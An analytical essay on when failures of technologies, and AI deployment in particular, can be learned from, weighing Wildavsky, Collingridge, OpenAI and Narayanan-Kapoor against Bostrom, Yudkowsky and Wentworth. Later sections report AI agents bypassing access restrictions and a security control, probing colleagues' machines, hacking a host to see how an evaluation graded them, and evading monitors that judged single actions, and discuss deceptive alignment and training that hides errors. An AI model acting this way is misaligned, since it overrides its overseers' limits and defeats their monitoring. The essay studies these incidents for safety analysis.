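# When AI failures in use can teach: survivability, detection and attribution

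## The three conditions for learning from a failure in use

Field learning is the improvement of a technology by using it, seeing what fails and correcting it. Engineers improved boilers, bridges and aircraft this way, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rely on it too. Many of them practise iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems in steps so that each release informs the safety of the next. Field learning works only if people survive the early failures, someone who can act on a failure finds out that it happened, and someone works out why. Whether AI meets these conditions is disputed. If it does, careful release is itself a source of safety; otherwise, developers have to get the important things right before release.

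Political scientists and philosophers of technology worked out these three conditions around 1980, mostly while arguing about nuclear power and toxic chemicals.

### The loop and what each condition protects

In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how American regulators dealt with five kinds of technological risk, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe ordinary trial and error as a cycle of setting a policy, watching its effects, correcting whatever went wrong, and repeating the last two steps. Adding a diagnosis step is useful because people can see an effect without knowing what caused it. The cycle then runs from trial to failure, detection, diagnosis and correction, and the corrected version becomes the next trial.

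An early episode in the history of pesticides met all three conditions: the losses were bearable, the people who suffered them were watching, and a simple test isolated the cause. Soon after American growers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers began to notice damage to their hives. Orchard owners were sceptical at first, but they needed the bees for pollination and so had reason to listen. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before spraying, and orchardists quickly did.

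Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. What has to be true for the hospital and the developer to learn from the omission?

The failure has to be survivable, meaning that it leaves people able to respond, correct the system and carry on. Detection, diagnosis and correction all require people to do them and some remaining control over the system. Survivability is always relative to a group. A lawsuit over the missed allergy might finish a small software company and end its learning, while other companies in the industry read about the case and check their own products. In the largest arguments about AI, the group is humanity. Public Interest's *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), an essay on government in anxious times, makes the same distinction: people can react to difficulties they can overcome, but they have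 to anticipate the ones from which they "could not recover".

For detection to succeed, someone who can fix the failure also has to learn of it in time. A failure is silent when nobody does. If the patient has a reaction and the ward puts it down to something else, the failure is silent. It is also silent if a nurse spots the omission, corrects the chart by hand and tells nobody, because only the developer can change the software. If the developer hears of it after ten thousand further summaries, the news has come too late for the patients in between.

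A failure can be diagnosed only if it is attributable, meaning that people can trace it to a cause specific enough that changing it prevents a repeat. The explanation "the AI made a mistake" is true but too vague to help an engineer fix the system. A more useful explanation would be that the system drops the last page of any record over a certain length. Morone and Woodhouse illustrate the difficulty of attribution with a police department that puts more officers on the subway and then sees crime fall. The tactic may have worked, or crime may have fallen because the economy improved or the weather changed. If crime rises instead, the tactic may still have helped while something else outweighed it. A department that draws the wrong lesson will apply it elsewhere and be surprised when it doesn't work.

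When a failure meets all three conditions, people learn what to change, but someone must still have the power and the will to change it.

### Irreversible failures and catastrophic ones

An irreversible failure is one whose effect or source nobody can undo. It may or may not be survivable. People often confuse irreversibility with catastrophe, but the difference matters for anything that depends on survivability. One of Morone and Woodhouse's examples is a contaminated aquifer that takes centuries to regenerate. A town that relied on it can pipe in water from elsewhere and ban the chemical that did the damage, so the town can learn from the failure even though the aquifer is still ruined.

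The source of a harm can outlast the decision to stop it. Farmers in parts of the Mississippi Valley stopped using arsenic sprays, but the arsenic stayed in the soil and kept spoiling rice crops. A drug company can take a bad pill off the market, and an AI developer can likewise withdraw a system that runs only on its own computers. But it cannot recall copies of a system that other people have downloaded.

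A failure can be catastrophic in scale and still be survivable in the sense that matters for learning. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that, by Morone and Woodhouse's figures, killed at least two thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand. The leak was irreversible for the dead, but investigators could reconstruct the long chain of errors behind it, and chemical companies around the world reviewed their safety procedures. Morone and Woodhouse comment that it should hardly have taken a catastrophe to reveal so large a class of hazard. Survivability is therefore a weak condition, and a failure that meets it may still be one that nobody should have risked.

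### Where the conditions come from

Researchers who studied decision-making largely agreed that people handle complicated problems by trial and error, since no analysis done beforehand is good enough to avoid mistakes. Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error* that without error there is no learning. But to Morone and Woodhouse, the environmental threats of the time seemed badly suited to this method, and they named four obstacles.

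One obstacle was catastrophic scale, because a trial in environmental policy can cover the whole globe and put billions of people at risk. Irreversibility was another, and delay was a third. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Harm builds up during the wait, and the problem gains momentum, so the same correction takes more effort and achieves less. The last obstacle was the number of chemicals, since American industry was using more than sixty thousand. Inspectors who took them one at a time would neglect most of them, and they could not start with the worst because nobody had the information needed to rank them.

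The last obstacle to detection is that a written report of a failure can go unnoticed among many others. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A similar flaw had appeared several years earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse, which had reported it. The report apparently got lost among the thousands that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received every year.

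Scale affects whether people survive a failure, while delay and number affect whether they notice it in time. None of the four concerns tracing causes. That enters later in the book, where Morone and Woodhouse give two necessary conditions: the effects of errors must be bearably mild, and "intelligible feedback" must arrive fairly promptly. The word "intelligible" covers what the three-condition version calls attribution. The three-condition version separates noticing a failure from tracing it because a failure can be widely reported and still have no known cause.

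The political philosopher Robert Goodin had set out similar requirements a few years earlier in "No Moral Nukes" (1980), an essay against nuclear power. Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only where errors will be small and people will recognise them quickly and can then correct them. Requiring errors to be small is stricter than requiring them to be survivable, and Bhopal would not meet the stricter requirement.

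Morone and Woodhouse's findings are a reason not to apply these conditions too strictly. They had expected long delays and severe consequences to make trial and error unworkable for chemicals, but they concluded that the long lag between trial and feedback on pesticides had slowed learning without preventing it. They came to treat mildness and feedback as matters of degree, and most of their book concerns the strategies regulators use to improve both. They also admit that the ecosystem had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly describes forty years in which environmental regulation lagged behind industry and then caught up, but counts this as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. The good record is therefore evidence partly that people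 can learn late and partly that these particular failures were survivable.

The same article also points out that most people who operate a nuclear reactor or an airliner will never experience a severe accident, and neither will most of the institutions that employ them. They therefore learn little about severe accidents directly from experience. They do learn about milder failures, which helps to the extent that mild and severe failures share causes.

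### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

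Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design or use, but it had no way of foreseeing smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were well known, but whole economies had grown up around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too. Late detection therefore lets harm accumulate and makes the eventual correction harder.

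Since Collingridge thought prediction hopeless in a technology's early years, he favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. A decision is highly corrigible, in his sense, when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little harm while it lasts, and when they can correct it quickly and at small expense. (In AI research, "corrigible" usually describes an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.) He also distrusted monitoring by only a few authorities. Genus and Stirling recount his example of lead in the 1930s, when the limit for safe exposure was based on one leading scientist's findings and was wrong.

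Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, divides the cost of corrigibility into the cost of monitoring, the cost of the error when it occurs and the time needed to correct it. Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. People advised to choose the most corrigible path therefore can't tell, when they have to choose, which path that is or how much money to divert from other aims to pay for it. Croy adds that some mistakes will be trivial, and that when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, it can be reasonable to give up some flexibility for speed.

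Croy is right that "stay flexible" does not specify how much to spend on flexibility. But Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's rule for cases where nobody knows the cost of control was to prefer options with low fixed costs, so that little is lost if the choice turns out badly. This rule helps developers choose between options, though it doesn't set a budget either. People also know more about a new technology's harms early on than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new machines often do harm by old mechanisms. A novel engine still burns fuel and emits pollutants whose behaviour chemists understand, and regulators have had most of their successes with harms of that sort. Croy takes a similar view, arguing that prediction improves by degrees and that developers should always keep some corrigible options among those they pursue. How reassuring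 this is for AI depends on how many of its failures work by mechanisms that people already know.

### Two drugs

Two medicines that doctors gave to pregnant women show how much noticing and tracing can depend on the form a harm happens to take.

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and women also took it for morning sickness. Babies began to be born with shortened or missing limbs, an injury that was obvious at birth and that most doctors had never seen. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the injuries to the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within days. Four years was fast for such a case, but far too long for the roughly ten thousand children affected worldwide.

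Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s in the hope of preventing miscarriage. The babies generally looked healthy, but in their teens and early twenties some of the daughters developed a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw in women so young. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston compared eight young patients with thirty-two women born at about the same time. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other women's mothers had.

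This unusually clear result depended on luck. Later estimates put the risk of this cancer at around one in a thousand exposed daughters. Because the normal rate at that age was close to zero, a few cases in one city were enough to make doctors look for a cause. If DES had caused the same number of extra cases of a common cancer in middle age, they would have gone unnoticed among the ordinary ones, and no doctor would have thought to ask a patient about a prescription from before her birth. Society survived both drugs, and both caused irreversible injuries. They differed in how long the harm took to appear, and doctors were able to learn from the slower case because the cancer was so rare at that age.

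### How silence uses up survivable failures

A simple model shows how the three conditions combine. Suppose a technology fails repeatedly, and each failure has a chance q of being terminal, meaning that nobody can respond to it and the learning stops. If people survive a failure, there is a chance r that they both notice it and trace its cause, which counts as a lesson. If they don't, nothing changes before the next failure.

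Any single failure then has three possible outcomes: ruin, with chance q; a lesson, with chance (1 − q)r; or a wasted failure, with chance (1 − q)(1 − r). Wasted failures only postpone the result, so the chance that a lesson comes before ruin is the lesson's share of the two outcomes that settle the matter:

(1 − q)r / ((1 − q)r + q)

If making the technology safe takes several lessons, each as hard to learn as the last, the chance of learning them all is this figure raised to the power of the number of lessons.

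| Chance that a failure is terminal (q) | Chance that a survived failure teaches (r) | Average number of failures until a lesson or ruin | Chance of one lesson before ruin | Chance of five lessons before ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

In the top three rows the failures are equally dangerous, and 99 in 100 are survivable. People get their five lessons about 85 times in 100 when r is 0.3, but only about 3 times in 100 when r is 0.01. At the lower value, people live through about fifty failures on average before they either learn something or meet the terminal one, and nearly all of those fifty are silent and teach them nothing.

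When r and q are small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of r to q. Compared with the third row, the second and fourth rows show that making failures ten times easier to learn from does about as much good as making them ten times less likely to be terminal. The value of r is the chance of noticing a failure multiplied by the chance of tracing a noticed failure to its cause. An r of 0.01 could mean that people notice one failure in ten and explain one in ten of those, or that they notice every failure but can explain only one in a hundred, in which case their perfect monitoring is of little use.

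The model assumes that failures are independent and that q stays constant, but neither is true of real technologies. The results depend heavily on the second assumption. If each lesson leads to a correction that halves q, the chance of five lessons rises from 0.85 to 0.94 in the well-observed case and from 0.03 to 0.22 in the silent one. If q instead doubles after each lesson, because people respond to success by building something more powerful, the chance drops to 0.38 in the well-observed case and below 0.001 in the silent one.

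Failures may be less independent than they appear. When many copies of one system share a fault, a hundred failures may amount to a single trial, and surviving them all is weaker evidence than surviving a hundred independent ones. Some causes are also easier to identify than others. An average r of 0.3 could mean that people identify the cause 60 per cent of the time for half the failures and never for the other half. The table would still give this technology a 97 per cent chance of a first lesson before ruin, but every lesson would concern the first half. If the terminal failure belongs to the second half, these lessons would not make it less likely, however many there were.

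## The case for learning by deployment

People who favour learning by deployment usually argue that AI companies can cope with their mistakes, and that releasing a system and learning from its use is safer than holding it back until somebody can show that it is harmless. Their reason is that people learn little about how a system fails if nobody uses it. The argument is older than modern AI, and its most forceful advocate was the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

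### Small dangers and large ones

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but argued that learning from error is usually the better strategy. He saw trial and error as a way to avoid or lessen big dangers by taking on small ones. He contrasted it with "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try something new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm.

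Suppose the system in the earlier hospital example drops an allergy from one record in five hundred. If the hospital tries it on a thousand patients and staff check every summary by hand, they should find about two omissions. If a region adopts the system without a trial and runs a million records through it, there will be about two thousand. A rule against any trial that might do harm would forbid the small trial as well as the regional rollout, so nobody would find the fault.

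Wildavsky also thought that the same thing often both protects and harms people. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview with Phillips, he said that chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but that people are still better off with chlorine than with the diseases they would otherwise catch. Banning everything harmful would remove the protection too. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, writes that Wildavsky wanted regulators to judge a technology by its net benefit.

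He used "resilience" to mean the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur, and called the opposite strategy "anticipation". He preferred resilience mainly because he thought people were bad at prediction. In the interview with Phillips, he recalled asking many people whether anyone had foreseen the important changes of his lifetime, such as computers or nuclear warfare, and finding no examples. People who rely on anticipation therefore spend heavily on dangers that never arrive, and have less left for the ones they failed to foresee. Nobody could have stocked a remedy for AIDS before the disease appeared, but an existing biotechnology industry could start looking for one once it did.

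Wildavsky did allow an exception, telling Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what they can do about it that isn't worse than the danger itself. Short finds the same rule in the book, which favours anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know how to respond. A catastrophe that nobody understands therefore doesn't qualify, however large it might be. Wildavsky applied this reasoning to genetically engineered organisms. Even the critics agreed that a disaster was unlikely, though they thought it could be severe, and he considered it foolish to give up large benefits to avoid such an unlikely danger.

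Wildavsky had been more cautious in his 1979 letter. He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came, and he granted that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. Losing control of a very powerful AI system would surely count among the most dangerous evils, so his 1979 position would justify precautions now. His later position would justify them only once people knew roughly how and when the loss of control would happen.

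Short accepts that people have to sample the unknown in small doses, but rejects one of Wildavsky's main inferences, that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving. Short replies that some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation, and that the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial.

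Wildavsky believed that a society stays safe by letting its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as firms do in a market. Short also points out that this works only if the parts fail independently, as when a restaurant goes bankrupt without closing the one next door. But when millions of people use the same AI model, a single fault can affect all of them at once.

### The current system as a teacher for the next

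OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted a version of this argument as policy. *How we think about safety and alignment* begins by describing how OpenAI changed its view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that transformed the world. On that view, developers could learn little from the toy systems and could only use them to practise being careful. OpenAI therefore initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses.

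OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual releases also give society time to get used to AI and discover how people misuse it.

This conclusion also depends on early failures being smaller versions of later ones. A chatbot might invent a court case, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) might invent an account number while paying a bill. The second mistake does more harm, but both may come from the same fault, in which case fixing it in the chatbot would probably make the agent safer. But developers can't learn how a stronger system would hide its mistakes by studying one that is too weak to hide them. Even if usefulness grew smoothly,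 new kinds of failure could appear along the way, and earlier releases would have taught developers nothing about them.

OpenAI concedes part of this, warning against assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems by default and calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI says it may limit the model to restricted settings or trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

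The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for present systems but doubts that progress is continuous in the way that matters. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, already looked like jumps that opened up new uses. A jump that made existing safety methods stop working would be more worrying. Failures might become far more dangerous at the same point, since an increase in capability could cause both. In thezvi's view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

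### Slow adoption as a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect small failures to come first for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Laboratories may improve AI methods quickly, but the methods make little difference until companies turn them into products and people and organisations change how they work, which takes decades. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories.

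Where mistakes can do serious harm, each step also has to be small. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the software. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to treat other AI systems the same way, demanding reliable work on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, people would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important.

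If they are right, the premise behind OpenAI's policy can hold even if capability jumps suddenly, because the tasks that people hand over will still grow gradually. Some of the early failures will also be informative. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The failure came to light only in use, but it could be attributed to one of the tool's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which had partly given away the answer in the test data.

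The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay predicts that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, so some failures will be harder to explain than others. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a fault in the product, but researchers still disagree about what social media's recommendation algorithms do to users.

The paperclip robot also has a fault that anyone can see, whereas an AI system that behaved well until it had acquired power would pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect developers to have advantages in solving it because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, because slow adoption by itself doesn't expose a system that behaves well whenever the stakes are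 low.

For the harms that get through, they recommend resilience, which they define more broadly than Wildavsky did to include preparations before the harm occurs, such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and stronger defences against cyberattack. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because many products would then depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. This position partly meets Short's condition about independent failures. But they acknowledge that promoting competition through open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever appeared.

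They have since qualified the argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming so far. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

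The largest revision came in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control during testing. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, count these incidents as evidence for continuity, because the behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They also admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

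That admission weakens the argument from slow adoption. Hospitals and banks may take years to trust a new model, but its developer runs it at full strength from the first day, often in many copies at once. Protection there has to come from the developer's own controls. Kapoor and Narayanan now want much more investment in those controls, and want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

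### OpenAI's long-running model

The most detailed example of the method is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. While a limited number of people inside OpenAI used the model under monitoring, it did things that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

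One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An AI model working on the contest found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then posting the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task when they met the same restrictions.

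In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security control blocked its first attempt, it worked around the control, and wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so. OpenAI's controls judged actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

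OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It reports that models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. Its researchers found that their models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When they trained this model to remember its instructions, it stayed within them for longer. They also built a monitor that reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions themselves.

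To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged all the misses low in severity. In one, the model explored other machines on the company's network without good reason and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

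The replay is useful evidence, though not a strict before-and-after comparison. OpenAI notes that the model might not attempt the same thing twice and that the reconstructed settings were imperfect, so some of the improvement could be chance. The company does not report how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed.

### How far the case meets the three conditions

The incidents were clearly survivable. The model was under OpenAI's control, and the company could stop it, change it and start it again.

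Even so, the public posting was a failure that could not be reversed. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used its method. Six successive record entries cite it. At least one entry that drew on it came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The posting did no obvious damage, since it described a better way to train a small model and other contestants benefited from it. But closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the posting had contained a customer's data or instructions for an attack.

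OpenAI also detected the failures in time to act, partly because it was monitoring the model and partly because they were easy to see. In one case the model posted its results on a public website, and in the other it described what it was doing. The evidence is weaker for failures that leave no such trace. OpenAI says it has observed no serious circumvention since restoring access, but how reassuring that is depends on how thorough its monitoring is.

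The case meets the attribution condition least fully. OpenAI found causes specific enough to work on, including controls that checked only single actions and the model's poor memory for instructions. Forgetting could plausibly explain why a model drifts from its instructions over a long task, but it explains less well why a model would meet a block, write that it was getting round it, and carry on. OpenAI also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' tools before restoring access. Like the police department with its subway patrols, it can't tell from the later good behaviour alone how much each change contributed.

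The case also bears on the premise that early failures are smaller versions of later ones. OpenAI's earlier models had not shown even a mild form of this failure, because they stopped when they met a restriction. The restrictions already had the weakness, but only a more persistent model exposed it. So OpenAI learned about this model mainly from a small trial of it, and much less from its predecessors. That closely fits Wildavsky's advice to court small dangers, but it gives less support to the idea that each generation of AI prepares developers for the next.

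### The objection from limited access

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a critic can deny that it supports releasing AI systems to the public. OpenAI says it could find the problems and pause access because the deployment was limited and monitored. If the first users had been millions of customers, the same behaviour would have happened in many places before anyone understood it. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could not have paused the copies. thezvi similarly distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment, and thinks developers can responsibly be far more aggressive with the closed kind because they have better options when something goes wrong. The case also doesn't address AI researcher John Wentworth's argument that iteration fails when people can't see the problem.

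OpenAI says that because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, developers should begin with limited access, watch closely, keep the ability to pause a model or roll it back to an earlier version, and expand access only after testing their corrections. This approach is a good answer to the objection that iterative deployment means releasing first and repairing later. It also resembles staged access, in which developers widen release step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that after release, cautious customers and regulators slow a model's spread into the uses where failure would matter most.

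Those who favour deployment also argue for going beyond limited access because small trials miss rare failures. If a fault appears once in a million sessions, ten thousand monitored sessions have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while a hundred million public sessions would produce it about a hundred times. Developers may have no practical way to find such a fault except through wide use, which is reasonable if the harm from each of those hundred failures is tolerable.

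## The case that the decisive failures cannot be learned from

Critics of learning by deployment accept that people can learn from small failures. They argue that people cannot learn from the AI failures that matter most, either because those failures would leave nobody able to learn or respond, or because they would look like successes until it was too late to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have concentrated on the first kind, while John Wentworth has written mostly about the second.

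### Risks that allow no second attempt

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk endurable if the people it hits can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole, because it would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. People might live through a disaster of the second kind, but it still wouldn't be survivable in the sense that matters for learning. If an AI system had taken control of every government and army, for example, the people left might understand exactly what had gone wrong and be unable to change it.

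Bostrom observed that humanity learned to handle dangers such as earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by going through them repeatedly, and that this experience shaped people's attitudes to risk. With existential risks, he wrote, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, before which some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they relied on calculation, which was possible because they already understood the nuclear reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what a new AI system will do.

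Bostrom accepted that experience is sometimes useful, since small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. In a later article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he added that people would have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time". Few institutions can do that, and clumsy attempts could backfire if governments used speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security bureaucracy. Wildavsky distrusted anticipation for similar reasons, but Bostrom thinks people have to attempt it for dangers of this kind, even if they do it badly.

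### The first critical try

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the best-known version of this argument for AI. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment may do little damage in a weak system, but at some level of ability a misaligned system could do something that nobody could stop, such as breaking into enough computers to build a successor more capable than itself. Yudkowsky calls the first time people run a system at this level the "first critical try". If that system is misaligned, he expects it to kill everyone, so nobody would be left to try again.

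Yudkowsky guesses that people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that they could work out what was in the textbook if they had a century of unlimited retries. He also accepts that developers can learn plenty from weaker systems. In the simple model of repeated failures, his view means that the chance of a terminal failure stays near zero for weak systems and rises to nearly one at the critical level. A long run of survived failures would then be poor evidence about whether people would survive a failure at that level. Yudkowsky expects several other developers to reach the same level within about two years, so one cautious developer could not avoid the critical try by stopping early.

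People sometimes get things right without a second chance, as with the space probes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can't fetch a probe back for repairs, but before launch they can shake it, freeze it and run it in a vacuum, which comes close to the conditions in space. Even so, they have lost many probes, and they learned from the losses because they could build another.

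Yudkowsky thinks AI developers can't safely test whether a system would seize power if it could. They would have to give it a real opportunity, and if it took the opportunity, nobody would be left to learn from the result. So they have to train and test it where failure is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where failure is dangerous. A bank faces a milder version of this problem, since it can watch a clerk handle petty cash for years without learning what the clerk would do alone with an open vault.

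He also expects some faults to appear only in very capable systems, and others to return after developers thought they had fixed them. His main example is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. If systems start to deceive about halfway through the sequence of problems that superintelligence brings, roughly half of those problems will appear only after that point. Developers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

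### Wentworth's selection argument

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) assumes that if trial and error works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives. Most possible futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore ones in which trial and error fails, and Wentworth concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those futures.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that iteration works for AI, leaving a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance that it doesn't, leaving a 90 per cent risk. The overall risk is then 39 per cent. Futures where iteration works contribute 3 percentage points and futures where it fails contribute 36, so the less likely case accounts for over nine-tenths of the risk.

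Whether researchers should work on the hard case also depends on how much progress they can make there, as one reader of the essay objected. With these numbers, removing a tenth of the risk in the easy case would do as much good as removing just under 1 per cent of the risk in the hard case. That low threshold favours the hard case, but even 1 per cent may be optimistic for researchers who get no feedback on whether their work is useful. Wentworth's starting assumption can also fail if people find a fault, understand it and leave it in place.

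### How the loop breaks

Wentworth begins with two familiar possibilities. One is that AI capabilities jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump already has to be safe, which rules out survivability. Such jumps have happened in narrow fields. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Go programs went in about a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The other possibility is that a system behaves well in order to deceive its developers. This rules out detection, because developers who see only good behaviour have nothing to correct.

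He thinks a less dramatic problem occurs more reliably. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay when the number rises. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time.

Wentworth argues that developers do the same thing when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the hospital's record summariser learned this way, a tidy summary that left out an allergy might score better than an untidy one with a note that a page was illegible. Training would remove the mistakes that raters notice and keep or even encourage the ones they miss. Detection then fails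 without any jump in ability or any intention to deceive, and developers have since measured similar effects in real models.

One objection is that organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that the hidden problems often do end in disaster, and that humanity has survived only because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. Bhopal fits this description well. His reply also means that the argument about hidden problems supports a prediction of extinction only if the technology involved is capable of causing it.

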